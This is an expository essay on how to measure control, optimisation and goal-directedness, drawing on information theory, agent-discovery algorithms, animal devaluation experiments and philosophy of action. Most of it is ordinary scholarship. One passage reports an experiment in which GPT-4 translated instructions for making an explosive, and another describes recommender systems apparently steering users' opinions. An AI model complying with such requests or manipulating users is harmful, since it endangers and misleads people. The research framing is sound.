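
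Now suppose somebody loads a fair die so that one face comes up with probability 0.5, another with probability 0.25, and each of the remaining four with probability 0.0625. Each face had a probability of 1/6 before, so the contributions are

- likeliest face: 0.5 × log₂(3) = 0.7925
- second face: 0.25 × log₂(1.5) = 0.1462
- other four together: 4 × 0.0625 × log₂(0.375) = −0.3538

and the total is about 0.585 bits.

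The goalkeeper's influence is 0.47 bits compared with an empty goal, 0.10 bits compared with a motionless keeper and 0.04 bits compared with a blindfolded one. The choice of baseline changes the answer more than tenfold. The divergence can be infinite if the system makes possible something that could not happen in the baseline.

*Do-Divergence* proves that a system's divergence from the blindfolded baseline is at most the mutual information between its actions and its observations, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. In the blindfolded baseline, the system takes each action just as often, but regardless of what it observes. The post applies this result to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and shuts a tiny door between two halves of a container so that all the gas molecules end up on the right. If the demon worked blindly, each molecule would be equally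 likely to end up on either side. Getting all n molecules to the right is therefore a divergence of n bits, so the demon's actions must share at least n bits of information with its observations. A wardrobe in the goalmouth does the same thing whatever the kicker does, so its influence measured against this baseline is zero.

The divergence has a serious limitation as a measure of control: it measures how much the probabilities have changed, but not in which direction. Suppose the person who loaded the die wins money on a six. If six has probability 0.5, the loading has tripled the chance of winning. If the loader mistakenly gives that probability to the one instead, six may be left with 0.0625, well below the original 1/6. The divergence is 0.585 bits in both cases, so a mistake can score as highly as a success, because the formula doesn't depend on which faces the probabilities belong to.

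### The kybit and its energy cost

*The Physics of Agency, Part 3* (2025), one of the Axio posts, calls this unit of divergence the kybit and presents it as a unit of control, as the bit is a unit of information. The coin and die examples come from that post. The new name adds a claim about intention that the formula gives no evidence for, because the result is the same whether or not anyone intended the change.

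The post also makes a claim about physics, which *The Physics of Agency, Part 4* (2025) calls the Law of Control Work. Exerting C kybits of control at temperature T is supposed to require at least

E = C × k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per kybit. Lifting a five-gram coin by a centimetre takes over a hundred million billion times as much, so nobody could estimate a system's influence from its energy use, even if the law were true.

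The formula comes from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of memory produces at least kT ln 2 of heat. If a device sets a coin to heads without detecting which side was up, two possible starting states lead to one final state, as in erasing a memory, and the lost entropy has to go somewhere else.

Landauer's principle is disputed. *Do-Divergence* accepts that it seems correct in practice, but repeats a complaint by John Earman and John Norton that Landauer assumed the second law of thermodynamics and then worked out how much heat erasing information must release for the law to hold. Norton denies that there is any foundational connection between information, computation and thermodynamics. The notebook *Landauer's Principle* records that its author once found the argument obviously correct, but has suspended judgement since reading Norton and another critic, Orly Shenker, in 2005.

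Even if Landauer was right, the Axio law doesn't follow. If nobody interferes with a gas held behind a partition, each molecule might be in the left half of the container 999 times in 1,000. If somebody opens the partition, each molecule is soon equally likely to be in either half. The divergence is about 4 bits per molecule, so the law requires at least 4kT ln 2 of work for each one. But the gas spreads out without anyone doing work on it, and could even drive a piston as it spreads. A defender of the law could reply that spreading is "drift", Axio's word for changes that increase entropy by themselves, and that only changes in the other direction count as control. That would save the law, but it would also mean that the person who opened the partition didn't control where the gas went, even though she decided it.

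The examples in *The Physics of Agency, Part 4* include a drone that adjusts its flight path and an animal that stores food for a time of scarcity. Both use energy, but so does everything that moves, so their energy use is no reason to think that the minimum depends on the divergence.

### Ranking outcomes by preference

One way to bring direction into the measure is to ask how good the outcome is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), ranks all the possible outcomes by the preferences of the agent or process under study, and then works out what share of them are at least as good as the one it achieved:

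optimisation power = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

With six equally likely outcomes, achieving the best one scores log₂(6) = 2.585 bits. The second best scores log₂(3) = 1.585 bits, because two of the six are at least as good, and the worst scores zero. If some outcomes are more likely than others in the baseline, the score depends on the combined probability of the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, instead of their number.

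This measure distinguishes the two loaded dice. If the loader prefers high numbers, and six has probability 0.5 and five has 0.25, the average score is about 1.80 bits. If one and two have those probabilities instead, the average is only 0.43 bits. A fair die averages 1.00 bits, so an average score has to be compared with the baseline's average, not with zero.

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so *Optimisation Measures* looks for a measure based on utilities, which are numerical scores for how good each outcome is. It lists six reasonable requirements, for example that the measure should rise and fall with average utility and should not depend on the scale used for utilities. It then proves that any measure meeting all six is the average utility minus the baseline's average utility, multiplied by a factor that may depend on the baseline and on the utilities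 themselves. The post takes this as moderately strong evidence that no choice of factor will produce an interesting measure, though a clever choice still might.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the requirement that the score for a set of probabilities be the average of the scores for single outcomes. His measure is the smallest divergence from the baseline that would have achieved a result at least as good. If the loader cares only about sixes, raising the chance of a six to one half while keeping the other faces equally likely takes 0.42 bits. The loaded die has a divergence of 0.585 bits, so about 0.16 bits went into making some of the other faces likelier than others, which didn't help the loader. In the version with the mistake, the score is zero, because leaving the die alone would have done better. *Optimisation Measures* subtracts a second term, the smallest divergence that would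 undo the harm, so that such mistakes get a negative score.

All these measures require knowing the preferences and the baseline beforehand. If thirty coin flips give a random-looking sequence, one could suppose that some mind wanted exactly that sequence, and credit it with 30 bits of optimisation power. More generally, *Defining optimization* points out that one can describe any course of events as optimal for producing exactly what it produced. Yudkowsky's answer is to accept a hypothesis about preferences only if describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the full description of what happens, and no simpler account does as well. For example, if a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to does not shorten the description.

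This is a sensible rule for choosing hypotheses, but it means that we must infer the aim from other evidence before calculating the score. A high score also isn't always evidence of an optimiser. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if any optimiser present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

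The score also depends on how much the surroundings contribute to the outcome. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, although it is no harder to press.

### Persistence, plasticity and optimising systems

The measures so far compare results. Another approach is to interfere with the system on its way to a result and see whether it still gets there. The philosopher Ernest Nagel identified persistence and plasticity as two signs of goal-directed behaviour. A system is persistent if it returns to its course after something knocks it off, and plastic if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) gives the example of a torpedo homing in on a ship. The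 torpedo is persistent because the sounds of passing whales draw it off course, but it turns back towards the ship when the whales have gone. It is plastic because it would find the ship whether it started from the south or the west.

Lee and McShea quantify both persistence and plasticity. They measure persistence as how much more likely the system is to move towards the goal than it would be by chance. They measure plasticity by how much the length of the path grows with the starting distance, compared with a system that heads straight for the goal. Whether the system arrives isn't a good enough test, because even something that wanders at random on an unbounded flat surface will get there eventually. They applied the measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient. The two properties seem to be partly independent, which suggests that systems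 can be more or less goal-directed along more than one dimension.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) develops a similar idea for whole systems, including both the thing that does the work and the thing it works on. An optimising system tends to move from any of a broad range of starting states, its "basin of attraction", towards a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, a program can find the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Builders will likewise replace a wall that a vandal removes overnight.

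A satellite does not qualify, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. Billiard balls do not qualify either, since moving one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap also fails, because although it keeps water in a bottle, nothing brings back a molecule that gets out. A tree qualifies, and can even regrow from its stump.

Flint does not claim that every optimising system is or contains an agent. Often no single part does the optimising. A man's liver, for example, does not optimise his bank balance just because he couldn't earn money without it. This position is reasonable for studying whole systems, but it leaves open which part, if any, is the agent.

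### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any starting point and settles there again after every push, so it is both plastic and persistent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau uses it as a standard counterexample to theories that define goals this way, since hardly anyone believes that the marble has a goal.

The marble also scores highly on the numerical measures. Suppose that on a flat tray it would be equally likely to stop on any of 1,024 equal patches, but in the bowl it always stops on the central one. The bowl's influence, compared with the tray, is then 10 bits, far more than the goalkeeper's. If we count the centre as the preferred place, the optimisation power is also 10 bits. Filling the bowl with thick oil would make the marble slide almost straight to the bottom, so by Lee and McShea's measures it should outscore a bacterium, which keeps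 tumbling off course. However, Lee and McShea do not present their measures as a test of whether a system is goal-directed. They set no threshold score, and intend the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

Even the blindfolded baseline doesn't exclude the marble if we treat the marble's position as an observation and its rolling as an action. A marble that rolled in directions unrelated to its position would seldom end up at the bottom.

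Nagel tried to exclude such cases by adding a condition about independent variables, and Bedau considers several readings of it. If it requires at least two independent variables to govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length while gravity pulls on the weight. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't help, because a magnet placed under a steel pendulum adds a second one. If the two forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes a genuine case, the mechanism that keeps the water content of a mammal's blood near 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, but each responds to the blood and not to the other.

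Nagel's later version requires that the system's own structure, not just the laws of nature, make corrections balance disturbances. Watt's governor meets this condition, because it stops regulating the engine when somebody disconnects it. But a bowl also meets it, because a smashed bowl no longer returns a marble to the bottom. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value. His counterexamples are convincing, but they show only that these particular conditions fail. Tugby, in *The property of goal‐directedness*, similarly finds that definitions based on what a system would do in other circumstances tend to be circular, trivial or open to counterexamples.

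Flint accepts the awkward result that a ball in a valley counts as a weak optimising system, then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If somebody builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops behind it, but a capable robot lifts it over. Flint treats this difference as one of degree, since the robot can cope with more kinds of disturbance than gravity can. A tiny change to the robot's memory could also make it take the ball to the top instead, while no comparably small change to the valley would send the ball there.

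In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea similarly allow that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, but deny that it is an agent, because the gravitational field that directs it is outside it. They argue that an agent is directed mainly by internal structures. A swimmer who leaves the shore to escape noisy children is acting, but one carried out to sea by a current is not. The distinction fits these cases, but it concerns the source of the movement, so measuring where the swimmer ends up could not reveal it.

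Measures of influence and robustness can therefore show whether a system shifts outcomes, how much and how reliably, but not whether anything aims at those outcomes. For example, a rock that happens to block a pipe can have a large and lasting influence on where the water goes.

A low score is equally weak evidence that a system has no aim. Lee and McShea cite the philosopher Israel Scheffler's 1959 objection to theories that explain goals by feedback. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, which do not exist and so cannot send back signals to guide the search. The example is also a problem for measures of influence, because the searchers had a goal and worked hard for it, but their efforts did not make finding the Grail any more likely.

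## How to tell intentional influence from accidental influence

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe changes where the water goes, but it doesn't aim at anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show what accidental influence lacks. If the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and the water would have flowed past it, whereas a plumber who wanted to stop the water would have looked for something bigger.

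Their test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects and it could learn of this. If it would, it has counterfactual adaptation. Unlike the rock, a company that sets its price to make the most profit has counterfactual adaptation, because it would change the price if it found out that its customers cared more about price.

Counterfactual adaptation lets us test whether influence is "intentional" in the sense of Axio's third criterion. Aiming at an outcome means that a system would change its behaviour if that behaviour stopped producing the outcome. We can apply this definition without referring to beliefs or desires, or assuming that the system is an agent.

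### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It reaches the square it was heading for with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are therefore

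going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants the cheese should go right. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four has the same effect, because the mouse is then more likely to end up on the right if it sets off to the left. If both changes happen together, going right is best again.

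A smaller change might not affect the mouse's behaviour. If the chance that the cheese is on the right falls only to 0.6, going right succeeds with probability 0.55 and going left with 0.45, so even a perfect mouse will keep going right. An experimenter who tried only this change could wrongly conclude that the mouse had no interest in cheese. Experimenters therefore need a guess about the goal to choose a change that should alter the behaviour.

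The mouse also needs a chance to learn that the cheese has moved. If the experimenter secretly moves it for a single trial, the mouse will go right and find nothing, even if it was looking for cheese. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse back on the ice many times under the new arrangement and recording what it does once its behaviour has settled.

### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

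To turn this test into an algorithm, Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism variable" for each ordinary variable, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. The ordinary variables here are the mouse's move, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism variable for the move is the mouse's policy, the rule by which it chooses. For the position, it is how slippery the ice is, and for getting the cheese, it is where the cheese tends to be.

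The investigator holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one, and checks whether the other responds. Doing this for every pair reveals which variables directly affect which. The mouse's policy responds to both how slippery the ice is and where the cheese is. Most physical mechanisms don't respond to one another this way; for example, moving the cheese doesn't make the ice less slippery.

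Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. Suppose the investigator hands out the cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Something is a goal if the policy still responds to changes in its mechanism after its effects on everything else have been cut off.

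The investigator must also check that the policy responds because of what the move achieves. Suppose she picks the mouse up as soon as it sets off and puts it in a random square. A mouse that learns of this has no reason to keep adjusting its direction to the cheese. A marble in a bowl would still set off downhill even if somebody always caught it and put it elsewhere. The marble's direction depends on the shape of the bowl but not on where rolling takes it, so that direction is not a decision.

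Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm correctly identifies decisions and goals if five assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption is that every agent responds as well as possible to every change, and real mice don't meet it. The algorithm can also go wrong when agents share a goal. For example, if a robot helps a person get what she wants, the algorithm treats them as one agent.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that somebody has to label the mechanism variables first. If we describe the same mouse without those labels, the algorithm finds no agent. This is a good objection to using the algorithm to define agency. It matters less for the experiment, because moving the cheese for one trial differs from moving it for every trial, whatever we call the variables.

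The test can also reveal influence that a system's designers didn't intend. Some people worry that programs which recommend articles or videos push users towards extreme opinions because this makes their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such models from records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people's opinions responded differently to what they saw, the model would change, and so would the program's recommendations. So by the adaptation test, the program may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

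A system that can't change may fail the test even though the process that made it passes. A thermostat passes only if we include its designers, and a trained AI policy that no longer learns may pass only if we include its training. Likewise, the lineage of bacteria that prepare for maltose adapts over generations, but the individual cell doesn't. In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's distinctions between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. In their account, adaptation varies in its speed, how well it works and the range of changes it covers. A verdict should therefore state what adapted and how long it took.

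### What a rat knows about its lever

Psychologists had been doing similar experiments on animals for decades. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether or not they pressed. They then taught some of the rats to dislike the food they had pressed for, and the others to dislike the other food. One way to do this is to follow the food with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, they let the rats press the lever but gave them no food.

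The rats that had come to dislike the food they earned by pressing the lever pressed it less. They could not have learned during the test that pressing now had an unpleasant result, because it produced nothing. Simply having acquired an aversion doesn't explain the difference either, because the other rats had acquired one too, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced, not merely that pressing it was worthwhile.

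Many later experiments use two levers, one for each food. In the procedure that *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* describes, a rat has an hour with either 25 grams of pellets or 100 millilitres of sugar solution, so that it gets tired of that food. It then has ten minutes with both levers and no reward. The researchers calculate

devaluation index = (presses for the other food − presses for the devalued food) ÷ total presses

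If a rat presses 60 times for the other food and 20 times for the devalued food, it scores (60 − 20)/(60 + 20) = 0.5. It scores zero if it presses both levers equally, however hungry or sleepy it is.

In *Actions and Habits*, Dickinson and Pérez count an act as goal-directed only if the animal wants the outcome and believes that the act causes it. When the outcome is food, researchers can test for the desire by changing the food's value. To establish the belief, they must also show that the effect of this change depends on the connection between the act and the food. This applies the standard theory of action to an animal without language, which Davidson would not have allowed.

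Adams and Dickinson's result also depends on the rat learning about its own reaction to the food. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that, after a single bout of illness, rats kept pressing for the food unless they had tasted it again before the test. The illness had changed how the food would affect them, but they could discover this only by tasting it again. A test that left out the second tasting could therefore have missed their ability to adapt.

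### When an act becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams reported that rats which had earned food with 100 lever presses pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats which had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit, because the sight of the lever seems to trigger it whether or not the animal wants the result. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a long series of studies replicated the effect of extended training.

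However, the amount of practice is not a reliable guide. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, pairing the reward with nausea made no significant difference to pressing after long training in any of three groups. But *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats still adjusted their behavior after at least 100 sessions. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, when the lever's appearance signalled the start of each trial, rats adjusted after one session but rapidly stopped doing so with further training.

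Dickinson argued in 1985 that whether an action becomes a habit depends on whether the animal continues to experience a connection between how much it does and how much it gets. If one press in ten brings food, a rat that presses 60 times a minute gets about six rewards a minute, and one that presses 30 times gets about three. If food instead becomes available about once a minute and the next press delivers it, both rats get about one reward a minute, so pressing faster gains almost nothing. Experimenters often use the second kind of schedule to produce habits. A very well-practised rat may also press so steadily that it no longer finds out what happens when it presses less.

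Habits have proved harder to produce in people this way. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) gave 74 students mild electric shocks to the wrists, which they could avoid by pressing the correct foot pedal. One group had two training trials with each signal and the other had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. If practice had formed a habit, the second group should have kept pressing the useless pedal more often than the first, but it did not. Four more experiments also failed to show this effect, including two that tried to repeat its only published demonstration in people. These results are weak evidence that people lack such habits, since 33 trials are few compared with years of driving to the same office.

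A simple adaptation test can mistake a rat that presses out of habit for a goal-directed one. If pressing starts to deliver the disliked food again, the habitual rat can adapt by learning from the results and stopping. In the test without food, it must combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. Psychologists count a rat as goal-directed only if it can do this before pressing.

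The simplest reinforcement learning programs would behave like the habitual rat, because their score for pressing the lever doesn't change when something happens to the food elsewhere. So to tell a goal from a habit, we need to know how the system learns of a change as well as whether it adapts. Passing the devaluation test is also evidence of the highest grade of prediction, because the rat uses what it knows about an act's result to decide whether to perform it.

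### The path an infant expects

Infants seem to judge whether something has a goal partly by whether it takes an efficient route. In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues repeatedly showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a larger one. When the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the block. In some trials the small circle made the same jump as before, and in others it moved straight to the large circle.

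Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. If these infants had only learned the movement, the straight path should have surprised them. Instead, they looked longer at the familiar jump, which was now unnecessary. A comparison group had seen the same jump at the start, but with the block out of the way, so the jump was never needed. Those infants did not look longer at the jump in the test. A later study found similar expectations at nine months but not at six.

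Gergely and Csibra concluded that infants who know any two of an action, its goal and the obstacles in the way can work out the third. Their reasoning is close to the idea of counterfactual adaptation, because something that aims at a place should change its path when the obstacles change.

But the experiment is evidence only about infants. The circle had no goal, because a programmer had drawn both its jump and its straight path. Efficient movement can show what goal a system would have if it had one, but to tell whether it has one, we also need to find out where the efficiency comes from.

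### Defining what an agent intends

An agent may not intend every outcome it influences. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that we intend an outcome if it is our reason for acting. More exactly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if a different action would become at least as good once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose, using invented figures, that the garage is worth £6,000 to him and the insurance pays £10,000, so the fire leaves him £4,000 better off. If the insurance would pay even without a fire, he would prefer to leave the garage alone and gain the full £10,000, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would gain him nothing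 and he would still prefer the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows that he will.

The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that grinds coffee beans to make coffee intends to have ground beans, since it would skip the grinding if somebody had already done it. An agent may also act for several outcomes together. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to reduce her tax, and none of these would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed either way, would make keeping the money just as good as giving it away. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but it is not in that set.

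All this depends on what the agent believes and wants, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They apply this to programs that play CoinRun, a video game where the player collects a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this program, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for going there. A program that had trained with the coin in many places did change course.

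Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system always does what is best for it and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. The habitual rat doesn't meet the first condition. Guaranteeing an outcome can also change other things by accident. For example, they asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused.

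Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make a bomb. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or changed how it balanced being helpful against being harmless. If the first explanation is right, it had no such intention. Observers therefore have to guarantee the outcome without giving the system other reasons to change its behaviour.

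### Scoring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott and colleagues' own measure gives a score instead of a yes or no. Following Dennett's intentional stance, they compare two predictions of a system's behaviour. One assumes the system chooses at random. The other assumes it pursues the goal with whatever competence best fits its behaviour, and is otherwise as random as possible.

score = average log-probability of its choices on the goal hypothesis − average log-probability if it chose at random

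Suppose a mouse can smell which way the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, predicting a random choice between two directions gives an average log probability of log(0.5) = −0.69. The best goal-based prediction gives 0.8 × log(0.8) + 0.2 × log(0.2) = −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because both are equally far from random.

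The score is zero if the system can't affect the outcome. It also depends on how easy the goal is, because success at an easy task is poor evidence of trying. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid world, the score for reaching it fell, even though the program was still doing as well as possible.

Unlike the adaptation test, the score depends only on what the system does in the situations observed, which seriously limits its use for identifying accidental influence. Suppose we treat the size of the pipe-blocking rock as its "choice" among eight possible sizes, only one of which fits. The rock would score log(8) = 2.08, three times as much as the perfect mouse. We can't exclude the rock by assuming that it doesn't choose its size, because a test should establish that. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals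 from ones that merely happen to fit, which would bring their measure closer to Kenton and colleagues' test.

Two further problems lead Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, to conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The first is that a mouse searching for cheese in a maze without any may look just like one wandering at random. The second is that it is unclear how finely to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry. Their conclusion seems too strong to draw from the second problem, since an experimenter can offer the mouse different cheese, or feed it first, and see what changes. But there is always a finer distinction that nobody has tested, so experiments can narrow down the goal but never fully specify it.

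More recent work also looks inside the system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model moving through a grid towards a target. They found that it encoded a rough map of its own position and the target's, and that its moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence can help distinguish a system with the wrong map from one that isn't trying to reach the target, which may be impossible from its mistakes alone.

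### The climber who lets go

In 1973 Davidson described a case that is still a problem for the standard theory of action. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand opens and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, yet he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

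In a related case from Ward and colleagues, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They argue that Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running him over, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. That explanation doesn't apply to the climber, who knows whom he is holding and what will happen if he lets go.

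If we treat the opening of his hand as a decision, Ward and colleagues' definition wrongly implies that he intended to be rid of the weight, because keeping his grip would be just as good if he were guaranteed to be rid of the weight anyway. MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't help either, because we would predict from his desire that he would let go.

The adaptation test works better, but only if we choose the right changes. The table compares the unnerved climber with one who drops his partner on purpose.

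| What we change | The climber who means to let go | The unnerved climber |
|---|---|---|
| He knows that a second rope would hold his partner | Keeps his grip | Probably keeps his grip, as the thought no longer frightens him |
| He stops wanting to be rid of his partner | Keeps his grip | Keeps his grip |
| The rope runs through a clamp that opens only when he squeezes | Squeezes | Loosens his hand |
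| His partner finds a foothold as the hand begins to open, and he no longer wants to let go | Can tighten his grip again | Cannot stop the hand from opening |

Unlike the first two changes, the clamp distinguishes the men, because fear opens the hand whether or not opening it would help. A single successful test of adaptation is therefore not enough. Kenton and colleagues' full procedure includes reversals of this kind, and assumes that an agent responds to them correctly. In 1979 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke similarly required that the details of an intentional movement depend on the details of the intention.

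One case that remains difficult is a surgeon who reads a paralysed man's intentions and stimulates his nerves so that his arm always moves as he intends. The movement adapts to every change, but some philosophers would say that the surgeon, not the man, moves the arm. Whether the man acts depends partly on whether we count the surgeon as a tool or as another agent, and testing the arm's movements can't settle that.

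In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued instead that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is happening, regardless of how it began. In his example, a driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and do nothing, but he is still in control because he is ready to brake or steer. The unnerved climber has no such control over his hand, as the last row of the table shows.

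This account convincingly explains what goes wrong on the rope, and we can test for guidance by disturbing a movement before it is complete. The account is less clear for very quick actions. A pianist may play a note too fast to correct it, although she can guide the passage as a whole. Guidance must also come from the person. Frankfurt notes that our pupils widen when the light fades, which is a purposeful adjustment but not something we do. He needs to distinguish guidance by a person from guidance by a mechanism inside them, which is close to the original problem. Defenders of the standard theory can also accept most of his point by requiring that an intention keep controlling the movement until it is finished.

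The example of the climber also raises a doubt about the experiments on rats. A rat might press a lever less because the lever reminds it of disgusting food and it shrinks away, and not because it has judged that pressing is no longer worthwhile. Offering a second lever doesn't fully remove the doubt, since the rat could be disgusted by only one of the levers. In 1996 Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained rats to push a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. When they devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Disgust at the pole could hardly explain this, because the rats had to approach the same pole to push it either way.

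## How far the verdict depends on who is judging

A slime mould placed at one end of a maze with food at the other sends tubes down every path, withdraws from the dead ends and settles on the shortest route. Hallgren describes how four kinds of specialist would judge it. A control theorist sees feedback loops correcting errors, which is a minimal kind of agency. A developmental biologist sees clear goal-directed behaviour. A computer scientist sees optimisation without a real agent. A cognitive scientist says it is not an agent because it has no memory system and no representation of a goal.

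Part of this disagreement is about facts. On Hallgren's account, the cognitive scientist expects the slime mould to react only to present conditions, but slime moulds slowed down when a cold spell was due, which is evidence against that. The four specialists could still accept the same experimental results and disagree about whether to call the slime mould an agent. In that case, it is much less clear that any of them is mistaken.

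### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but someone who has filled the clock with liquid helium will need the physical stance.

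The intentional stance treats something as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. This works on people almost all the time, and also on clams and chess computers. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always "wants" the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, and used this idea to protect a water pump.

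Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. He then raises the obvious difficulty that we can predict a lectern's behaviour this way too. If we say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we would correctly predict that it will stay put.

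Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With a person or a chess computer, the stance is often the only practical way to predict behavior.

This seems to make agency depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, so they would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something real. They could predict how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords would move as he ordered 500 shares, but they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

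The reply is convincing, but it changes the reason for excluding the lectern. If a thing failed whenever an observer could predict it without the intentional stance, people would fail when judged by the Martians, who can predict them that way. A better reason is that the lectern's supposed desire doesn't connect different movements that lead to the same result, since the lectern also stays in the corridor if somebody wheels it there.

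### Real patterns and rival predictions

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett made this idea more exact. Data contain a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it, if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. For example, listing the colours of 900 black or white dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular black bars with nine errors, we can send the rule for the bars and the positions of the errors instead. Each position takes ten bits, so the list of errors takes only 90. If the dots are random, no rule makes the description shorter.

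Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour. He imagines a vast configuration in the Game of Life that plays chess. We could predict what it will do by applying the Game of Life's rule to trillions of cells, or by working out White's best move. The second method is much quicker, although it will sometimes be wrong.

Because such predictions are imperfect, two observers can use different patterns equally well. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones have different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. They usually make the same predictions, and each treats his own failures as noise. Brown may predict that Ella will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones may do just as well over the long run, and Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about whose account describes her real beliefs.

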